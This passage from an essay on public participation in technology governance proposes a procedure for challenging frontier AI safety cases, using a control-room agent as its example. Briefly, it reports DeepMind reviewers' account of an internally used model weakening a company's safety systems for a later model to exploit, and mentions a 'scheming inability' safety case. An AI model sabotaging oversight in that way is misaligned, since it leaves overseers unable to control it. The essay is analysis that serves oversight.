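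Adopted proposals may also be the ones officials already wanted. In the Spanish study, governing politicians and the responsible officials both fully supported 78% of proposals. If the adoption rates in the table applied to all of them, roughly nine in ten of the proposals that councils fully carried out would have had that support. Font and colleagues think many of these would have gone ahead even if no citizen had asked. However, some interviews took place years later, and officials may have wrongly remembered supporting whatever they ended up doing, which would make prior support look more important than it was.

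The environmental research has a similar problem. Jager, Challies and colleagues, in *Does Participatory Governance Benefit Environmental Outcomes?*, found strong correlations between participation and environmental protection across 307 cases. Most of these largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for the public authority's own goals. Authorities that wanted strong protection also tended to involve people more, so participation could appear to cause protection that the authority had already intended.

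Giving participants influence over the decision and discussing it thoroughly were both still associated with stronger protection. Citizens' involvement helped in disputes over where to put a facility, and more intensive communication helped where earlier attempts to decide had failed. The Belgian repository case met both conditions.

Checking only whether a decision matches what citizens recommended can also mislead. *Deliberation and Policy-Making* (Jacquet and Van der Does, 2020) reviews 131 publications on how citizen panels affect policy, 105 of which considered whether decisions matched recommendations. It describes a Canadian exercise on energy in which later policy matched the recommendations. A closer study found that bargaining between politicians and interest groups had produced the policy, and that the citizens had very little influence on it.

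A mismatch can also hide influence. Canada's citizens' juries on xenotransplantation led to no clear, immediate change in policy. But a decade later, researchers interviewed people who had been involved and found that health officials had adopted new procedures for consulting the public. Only 16 of the 131 publications investigated whether there were lasting changes like these. The same reviewers note in *The Consequences of Deliberative Minipublics* that handing out questionnaires at the end of an event is much easier than tracing its effects years later.

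### How challenges fail

Some consultations come too late. In the xenotransplantation study, politicians in some countries had made their decisions before the citizen consultations ended. By that stage, changing course means reopening agreements with other people, so participants can often affect little more than how officials present the decision. The experts who criticised DeepMind's safety case were also too late, because the company had already released the model.

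A consultation can also start in time but leave out what people care about most. Hennen describes research on public involvement in authorising the release of genetically modified organisms. The procedure considered only scientific evidence of risk, so it excluded objections based on values. Hennen thinks this may be hard to avoid when an authority must make a legally sound ruling, but not when it is only seeking advice.

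Even without a legal restriction, developers may set such concerns aside. In *Making the invisible visible*, Lucivero, Delvenne and van Oudheusden (2019) give the example of worries about whether food is natural, which developers tend to treat as a "soft" impact, less important than one they can measure. The article also points out that organisers often ask citizens to discuss values but not how experts have selected and presented the facts. If the Cumbrian farmers had been limited in this way, they could have discussed fairness but not what sheep eat.

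Officials can respond to a consultation by acting only on the proposals that suit them. In 32 of the 39 Spanish exercises, the council fully carried out some of the sampled proposals but not all. An average exercise produced 53 proposals, so councils had many to choose from. They could also change a proposal and still claim to have acted on it. For example, one activity that participants had wanted on weekdays took place only at weekends. Councils may have good reasons to reject or change a proposal, but unless they publish those reasons, participants cannot tell whether the council is just avoiding a difficult demand.

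A challenge can fail before anyone judges its merits if companies withhold the data it needs. San Francisco had too little data to show how often the driverless taxis failed, and the companies held the rest. When a decision-maker expects the challenger to prove harm, the company therefore has a reason to disclose as little as it can.

Depending on a sponsor causes subtler problems. Hennen admits that organisers can steer a panel through their choice of members, topics and moderators, but he compares this to fraud in science, which people try to prevent with rules without giving up on science. He also thinks it matters whether the organiser is committed to independence or is a ministry's contractor. METR's experience suggests that even an organisation that AI companies do not pay can come under pressure, because it needs their cooperation.

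Organised interests can dominate a process meant to serve everyone. According to CORDIS's *Participatory technology assessment*, a European Commission summary of the xenotransplantation study, scientists and industry had a very strong influence on policy, while animal welfare groups struggled to take part. In the environmental study by Rose and colleagues, decisions about shorter-term problems were less protective when economic interests were better represented, and more protective when conservation interests were. Campaigners can also dominate, as they did at the open meetings of Britain's GM debate.

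Volunteers also run out of time. A company can pay people to attend every hearing, but its opponents may have only a few experts who can follow the technical argument. The nuclear intervenors' lawyer complained about this, although he was bargaining with the AEC and so had a reason to stress the burden.

Finally, a challenge can delay a project without making it safer. Critics of the SPICE balloon test mostly accepted that it was harmless, so postponing it could not make it safer. The delay did allow more debate about geoengineering, which was part of its purpose, but nobody learned whether the balloon would have worked.

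Delay does harm when the technology turns out to be beneficial. If San Francisco had won the limits it sought on Waymo, it might have slowed the growth of a service that the company's researchers later found to be safer than human driving. Nobody could have known this from the data available in 2023.

### Invited deliberation or outside pressure?

The people who organise official forums can control the topic and ignore the result, so some challengers may do better to stay outside those forums. One researcher whose work Jacquet and Van der Does review concluded that the European Union used citizen panels to look open to the public without letting the panels affect its main decisions. Hennen says governments naturally think of participation as something they invite people to do, not as a way to mobilise protest.

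Three of the strongest cases support the argument for pressure. AIDS activists protested before they got seats on research committees, Belgian councils rejected the waste agency's first plan, and the nuclear intervenors threatened to delay licences. Each group gained a meaningful role because it had first made it difficult for officials to proceed without it.

But pressure alone did not settle the technical details. AIDS activists also had to propose workable rules for trials, and Belgian residents had to study the plans for the repository. Without such work, a decision-maker may give in to pressure but leave the technical problem unsolved.

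Protest can also fail. The petition against SPICE probably did not cause the project's delay, and Ralph Nader tried and failed to close reactors through the courts. Even successful pressure can have bad effects. Demands for faster access to AIDS drugs helped some patients, but also encouraged officials and doctors to rely on early results that did not always hold up.

Invited panels can be more independent than their critics suggest. Hennen cites a comparison of seven citizen panels on genetically modified food, all of which wanted more caution than scientists and industry had hoped for. Organisers therefore do not always get the answer they want, although the comparison is not evidence that anyone acts on what panels conclude.

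The large studies cannot settle the argument because they compare different kinds of official participation and leave out most protests and lawsuits. In the AIDS, Belgian and nuclear cases, the two approaches worked together. Conflict gave officials a reason to negotiate, and the challengers then had enough technical knowledge to ask for something specific.

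## A procedure for public challenge of a frontier AI safety case

A law could give people who challenge frontier AI developers both leverage and the technical help to use it well. No country has a complete procedure for this, but most of the parts exist in other fields. A hypothetical model release shows how they could fit together.

A developer has built an AI agent that writes software updates for the control rooms of electricity companies. It wants to sell the agent in one country for a year. An engineer at the electricity company must approve each update before it takes effect. The developer's safety case claims that, used in this way, the agent cannot cause severe harm. A public office set up by Parliament for this purpose will decide whether the agent can go on sale.

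### Who should challenge which part

| Part of the developer's case | Suitable challenger | A possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm means a blackout that cuts off a million people for a day | A lay panel | Ten blackouts affecting 200,000 people each would not count |
| An engineer checks every update | Control-room engineers, and people who depend on the power supply | On busy days an engineer approves sixty updates and barely reads them |
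| In tests, engineers caught every harmful update that the developer had planted | Independent experts | The engineers in the tests had only ten updates a day to read |
| If engineers catch harmful updates in tests, they will catch them at work | Independent experts | Two updates could be harmless separately and harmful together |

Deciding how large a blackout people should have to accept is a value judgement, and companies now make many such judgements themselves. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying that the world should tolerate "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. Most people accept some risk from electricity, cars and medicine, so the statement is not outrageous, but it leaves open who decides which bad things to tolerate, and how many.

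*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that ordinary citizens are well suited to deciding how much risk a society should bear, and to reviewing later whether institutions kept to the agreed limits. It advises against asking them to diagnose a technical failure, because diagnosis needs speed and specialised knowledge and could spread dangerous information. In the example, the panel would therefore set one definition of severe harm for all AI agents in control rooms before any developer applied. If the panel decides that everyone who loses power during the year must count, however many blackouts are involved, the developer has to redo its estimate.

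The control-room engineers know what approving an update involves at the end of a night shift. The Danish rules would have excluded them from a consensus conference for knowing too much about the subject, but here the office wants that knowledge. Their union could choose some of them, since an employer might pick people unlikely to embarrass it. People who use ventilators at home could explain why even a blackout of a few hours is dangerous.

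The experts examine the tests and the developer's reasoning. *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (IBTimes UK, 2026) notes that the companies currently select their own outside evaluators. In the example, the public office chooses the experts and pays them from a levy on developers, so that no developer can end their contract.

### From publication to decision

1. The developer publishes its safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers obtain a description of the whole system and its surroundings, the developer's analysis of hazards, and an explanation of how long the case will stay valid. DeepMind had not published any hazard analysis of this kind. The office does not start the clock until all of this is public, apart from secrets that it has agreed to protect.
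2. For six weeks, anyone can submit a counter-case. It has to identify a step in the argument and give a reason to doubt it. The office's staff help people who have a good objection but have never seen a safety case. The engineers report that they approve up to sixty updates a day, and the experts find that the tests used ten.
3. The authors of the safety case answer questions in public for two days, as government experts did in the nuclear hearings. An engineer asks whether anyone tested what happens at sixty updates a day. Nobody did.
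4. The developer has two weeks to answer every distinct objection in writing. It can accept an objection, refute it with evidence or admit that a doubt remains. It offers to stop the agent from sending any engineer more than ten updates a day.
5. The office decides at a stage gate. It can approve the release, approve it with limits or ask for more evidence, and it has to give reasons for rejecting an objection. It approves the agent with the limit of ten, once the developer has tested pairs of updates and shown that its new estimate meets the panel's definition.

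The limit on updates is a technical decision, and the written record shows who prompted it. Most of the earlier cases had no such record. However, the record does not show whether the developer would have added the limit anyway.

| Element | Closest precedent | What is untested |
|---|---|---|
| A lay panel defines severe harm | Danish panels advised parliament on technology | Making a panel's definition binding on a developer |
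| Workers and users challenge claims about use | Belgian residents helped design a waste repository | Doing this for an AI model in a few weeks |
| The developer pays for experts it does not choose | Belgium's waste agency paid for residents' second opinions | A levy to fund experts on frontier AI |
| Outsiders write counter-cases | Six reviewers wrote three against DeepMind's case | Inviting them from anyone before release |
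| The authors answer questions in public | Opponents questioned officials in the nuclear hearings | Doing this in two days, when some evidence is dangerous |
| The developer answers every objection | American agencies must answer significant comments on proposed rules | Placing the same duty on an AI developer |
| Release waits for a stage gate | Drug approval, and the SPICE balloon test | Making the release of a frontier model depend on its developer's answers to the public |

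### Staff time and delay

Published reviews give a rough idea of the work involved. The first three rows of the table are based on the DeepMind review (one day a week for three months), METR's study of Anthropic's research speed, and the Danish panels. The next three rows are assumptions.

| Work | Calculation | Person-days |
|---|---|---|
| Experts study the published case | 6 people × 13 days | 78 |
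| Experts examine confidential evidence | 2.5 people × 11.1 weeks × 5 days | 139 |
| The lay panel meets | 15 people × 8 days | 120 |
| Workers and users prepare and give evidence | 12 people × 5 days | 60 |
| The developer prepares answers | 4 people × 20 days | 80 |
| The office runs the procedure | 3 people × 60 days | 180 |
| Total | | 657 |

At 220 working days a year, 657 days is about three years of one person's work. Even at an assumed $2,000 a day, that would cost about $1.3 million, which a frontier developer could easily afford. The panel's share would fall if one definition covered several products.

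Finding enough experts would be harder. Each review would take 217 expert days, so if five developers each released four models a year, the twenty reviews would take 4,340 expert days, enough to occupy about twenty people full time. METR has only about 35 employees, and they have other work to do.

Five experts working full time could finish the 139 days of confidential work in just under six weeks, while others studied the published case. A week for questioning, two for replies and one for the decision would bring the delay to ten weeks. This is optimistic, since even the simplest reactor hearings should take about six months under the new American rules, and the DeepMind review came out ten months after the model's documentation.

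Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6 between 22 May 2025 and 5 February 2026, an average of about twelve weeks apart. A ten-week procedure that began when a model was ready would therefore take up most of the time before the next one. Each model would reach customers later, but the company need not release fewer models, since it can train one while the office reviews another. The delay also matters more as development speeds up. If a developer improves its models twice as fast as before, as METR estimated for Anthropic, a ten-week wait holds back as much progress as a twenty-week wait used to.

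### Fitting the review to the pace of development

Much of the work does not require the finished model. While the developer is still training the agent, the engineers can describe their control rooms and experts can check the overall argument. If six of the ten weeks overlapped with the developer's own work, the extra delay would fall to four weeks. But people may spend time challenging a version that the developer then changes.

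The office could also exempt small updates, but developers would then have a reason to call every update small, much as Google relied on evaluations of an older model when it upgraded Deep Think. An expert would have to check each exemption, and many small changes could still add up to a different product. Urgent security fixes can't wait even four weeks. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that citizens could agree in advance on what officials may do in an emergency. They could later review whether the officials kept within those limits.

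A gate before public release can also come too late, because the developer's staff may already have used the agent for months. The DeepMind reviewers describe how a model used inside a company could weaken the company's safety systems, either deliberately or because people relied on it too much, and how a later model could then exploit the weakness.

Feakins and colleagues argue that a safety case should start at the beginning of development and continue until the system goes out of use. When engineers judge whether an aircraft engine is safe, they rely on the decisions they made while designing it as well as on test results. Feakins and colleagues complain that frontier AI safety cases concentrate on whether a finished model behaves badly.

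One remedy is to add an earlier gate, before a developer gives a new model access to the company's important systems. The developer would notify the office confidentially, embedded evaluators would carry out a short review, and the public would see a summary later. California already requires developers to send officials summaries of the risks from internal use, but officials do not have to approve that use. An internal gate would slow the developer's own research, and the public could object only after the model was in use. Officials would also have to decide which of a company's many internal versions counted as new.

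### Dangerous and commercially secret evidence

An attacker could learn from the test results in the example which harmful updates engineers find hardest to spot. The developer may also want to hide how it trained the agent. Dividing the safety case among different challengers reduces this problem, because only the experts, and not the lay panel or the engineers, need the secret material for their part of the work.

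Courts often face the same difficulty with trade secrets. A judge can issue a protective order that lets the other side's lawyers and experts read a document but forbids them to disclose or misuse its contents. The office could apply similar rules to commercial secrets and keep the most dangerous material in a secure room that only a few experts could enter.

It would also publish a list of everything withheld, giving the reason for each item and the step of the safety case that depends on it. An official, not the developer, would settle disputes about redactions. In METR's study of research speed, by contrast, Anthropic decided what to remove. If a step relied on evidence that no independent expert had seen, the office would treat that step as unsupported.

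This arrangement has two drawbacks. The public still has to trust the experts, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely. A leaked method of attack could hurt people who had nothing to do with the dispute, unlike a leaked business plan, which would hurt one company. It may be right to accept a weaker public challenge when the evidence includes methods of attack.

### Fake comments, rivals and silence

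If anyone can submit an objection, one person can use AI to submit a million. Simpler software has already caused this problem. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its rules for internet providers, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake.

The office should therefore give no weight to the number of comments. Staff could use AI to group comments that make the same objection, then check a random sample of those it set aside. They could still miss an unusual objection if the AI sorts it wrongly, and unusual objections may be the most valuable. A named person would have to take responsibility for each counter-case and be available for questions. This would discourage some employees with inside knowledge, so the office would need a confidential way for them to contribute.

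Rival developers could submit plausible objections just to delay a competitor. Drug companies have petitioned the FDA against cheaper versions of their medicines. Since 2007, American law has barred the agency from delaying approval of such a medicine because of a petition unless it finds the delay necessary to protect public health. An AI office could adopt the same rule, set a fixed deadline, and require challengers to declare who paid for their counter-cases. It should not exclude rivals, because they are among the few who understand how these systems fail. A fixed deadline could still cut off an honest challenger, and a rival could secretly pay someone else to object.

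Criticism may also make developers publish less, as the DeepMind reviewers feared. The remedy is to require the same minimum disclosure from every developer and to keep the gate closed until the developer has published it. Developers may then publish only the minimum. Anthropic responded to California's law by writing a separate framework that was thinner than its existing policy. The office could encourage developers to publish more by releasing a list of the objections that a safety case had survived.

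### Two warnings from older safety cases

After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, killing eleven people, Americans debated whether to require safety cases for offshore oil and gas, as Britain does. Rena Steinzor, an American law professor, argued against doing so in *Lessons from the North Sea* (2011). One of her objections was that companies wrote the British cases and a regulator assessed them, while the public had little chance to see or contest them. A frontier AI safety case that went only to a regulator would have the same fault.

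The second warning is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod already had a safety case, mostly written by its manufacturer, BAE Systems. The Nimrod Review (2009), led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case had missed the main dangers. The people involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for thirty years, so the work became a paperwork exercise. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. An independent adviser, QinetiQ, had supported the work without checking it properly.

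If the Nimrod's safety case had been published, an outsider could have seen how many hazards were still open and asked why, though publication alone would not have fixed the case. Engineers call failures like this one "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues worry that frontier developers could repeat it if they write a safety case at the end of development to confirm a decision they have already made.

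AI can also produce empty paperwork. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that it can write a coherent safety case that nobody in the company really understands. They want the person responsible for a release to state what they understand and what they do not. Others would test whether that person can explain the case, predict what would happen if conditions changed, and revise the case when someone finds a fault. They devised such tests for an imaginary robotics company but have not tried them on real decision-makers.

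In the control-room example, the public questioning could include the executive who wants to release the agent. An executive who understood the safety case should be able to say what would happen if an engineer had to check sixty updates instead of ten. A company could coach its executives, and no one can understand every part of a large system. But unseen questions are harder to prepare for than a form.

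Barrett and colleagues also point out that customers would benefit from safety cases for the models they buy, but developers do not currently supply them. An electricity company has to keep its own control room safe, so, like the campaigners, it may want the developer to publish the safety case.

### Landemore and Tang's assembly on the pace of AI

The control-room procedure deals with one product in one country, so it can't settle how fast companies should develop more powerful models in general. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly for this question, representative of humanity's diversity and independent of governments and AI companies. Hélène Landemore is a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs. Their earlier article with Andrew Sorota, *Why picking citizens at random could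 be the best way to govern* (2023), also argued for involving randomly chosen citizens.

They were responding to a sudden change of tone among AI companies. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower progress at the frontier, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that the executives who backed Amodei did not help work out the details.

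Landemore and Tang compare the situation to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but any of them can catch a hare alone. Each hunter would rather share the stag, but may chase a hare for fear that someone else will. Similarly, each company or country might prefer a shared slowdown but keep racing because it does not trust its rivals.

A hypothetical example shows why trust matters. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each of two countries, racing is worth 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. If a country believes its rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average, which is better than racing if *p* is above 75%. Landemore and Tang want inspections to check whether everyone has slowed down, and a witness whom all sides trust. Both could raise *p*. They argue that evaluators engaged by the companies,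 using the companies' own risk thresholds, cannot reassure a rival government.

But the argument holds only if both sides prefer the shared slowdown. If racing against a rival that has slowed down is worth 5, racing is always the better choice, and a trusted witness makes no difference. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected calls to slow down that September, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". If he meant it, he thinks the leader gains most by continuing to race. An assembly might change that view by showing that people in many countries want a slower pace, but inspections alone would not.

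The assembly's authority is also open to dispute. Its members would be chosen by lot, so nobody could vote them out, and most of the world would have had no part in appointing them. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, a blog post, complains that earlier proposals of this sort left the results non-binding and ignored the power struggles of real democratic politics. The essay it is based on, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics*, argues that research on AI and democracy has focused too much on random selection and deliberation. Those complaints concerned schemes linked to AI companies. Landemore and Tang's assembly would be independent of those companies, but that would not give it power over governments. The United Nations has two new bodies on AI, one to assess evidence and the other to build agreement, and neither can impose a speed limit.

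Michigan has tested whether people chosen by lot can handle a technical decision. In 2018 its voters created a commission, selected largely at random, with final authority to draw the state's electoral districts. Bagenstos (2026), in *Lottocracy as a Protector of Democracy?*, considers its first maps a success overall because they treated the parties fairly. But federal judges struck down several Detroit districts as unconstitutional racial gerrymanders. The commissioners had followed mistaken advice to keep the black share of the voting-age population between 35% and 45%, despite their own doubts and loud objections from Detroit residents.

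Bagenstos, who helped draft the law behind the commission, faults it for relying on a single outside lawyer for advice on voting rights. He wants commissioners to hear experts who disagree, and to have the confidence to decide between them. An assembly on AI would need such a range of experts even more, because many specialists work for the AI companies or depend on them for access. The lay panel in the control-room example should have at least two advisers with different views.

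Enforcement is the hardest problem. Tang often cites a Taiwanese assembly on fraudulent online advertisements as a success. By Tang's account, the government sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers in 2024 and selected 447 people, who deliberated online in groups of ten. 85% agreed on a package of measures, and the rest said they could live with it. Several parties then supported the measures in parliament, and advertisements impersonating people fell by 94% within a year. Tang was a minister at the time and is not a neutral judge of how much the assembly contributed. But Taiwan's parliament could turn the recommendations into law, and there is no equivalent parliament for the world.

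*There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (Tang, 2026) recognises that promises are not enough. It compares relying on AI companies' voluntary pledges with the situation before the Montreal Protocol, when manufacturers had little reason to stop using gases that damaged the ozone layer. The protocol set a date for ending their use, but governments negotiated and enforced it, so it is a better precedent for a treaty than for an assembly. In an interview the same month, Tang said that translation and other tools known to be safe should keep accelerating, while computing power moved away from the least understood systems. Inspectors would then have to distinguish those systems from the safe tools, which is harder than enforcing a ban on a particular gas.

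Landemore proposes a separate plan in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that would start faster and require less. AI companies would use their chatbots to ask people around the world what AI should do and should never do. Online deliberation would follow, then local and national assemblies, and finally a global one. Landemore admits that the early results would have limited legitimacy and that no court could enforce the final document. It would work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, by giving campaigners something to cite and damaging the reputations of governments that ignored it. That influence could take decades to build, whereas the office in the control-room example has to decide on the agent in ten weeks.
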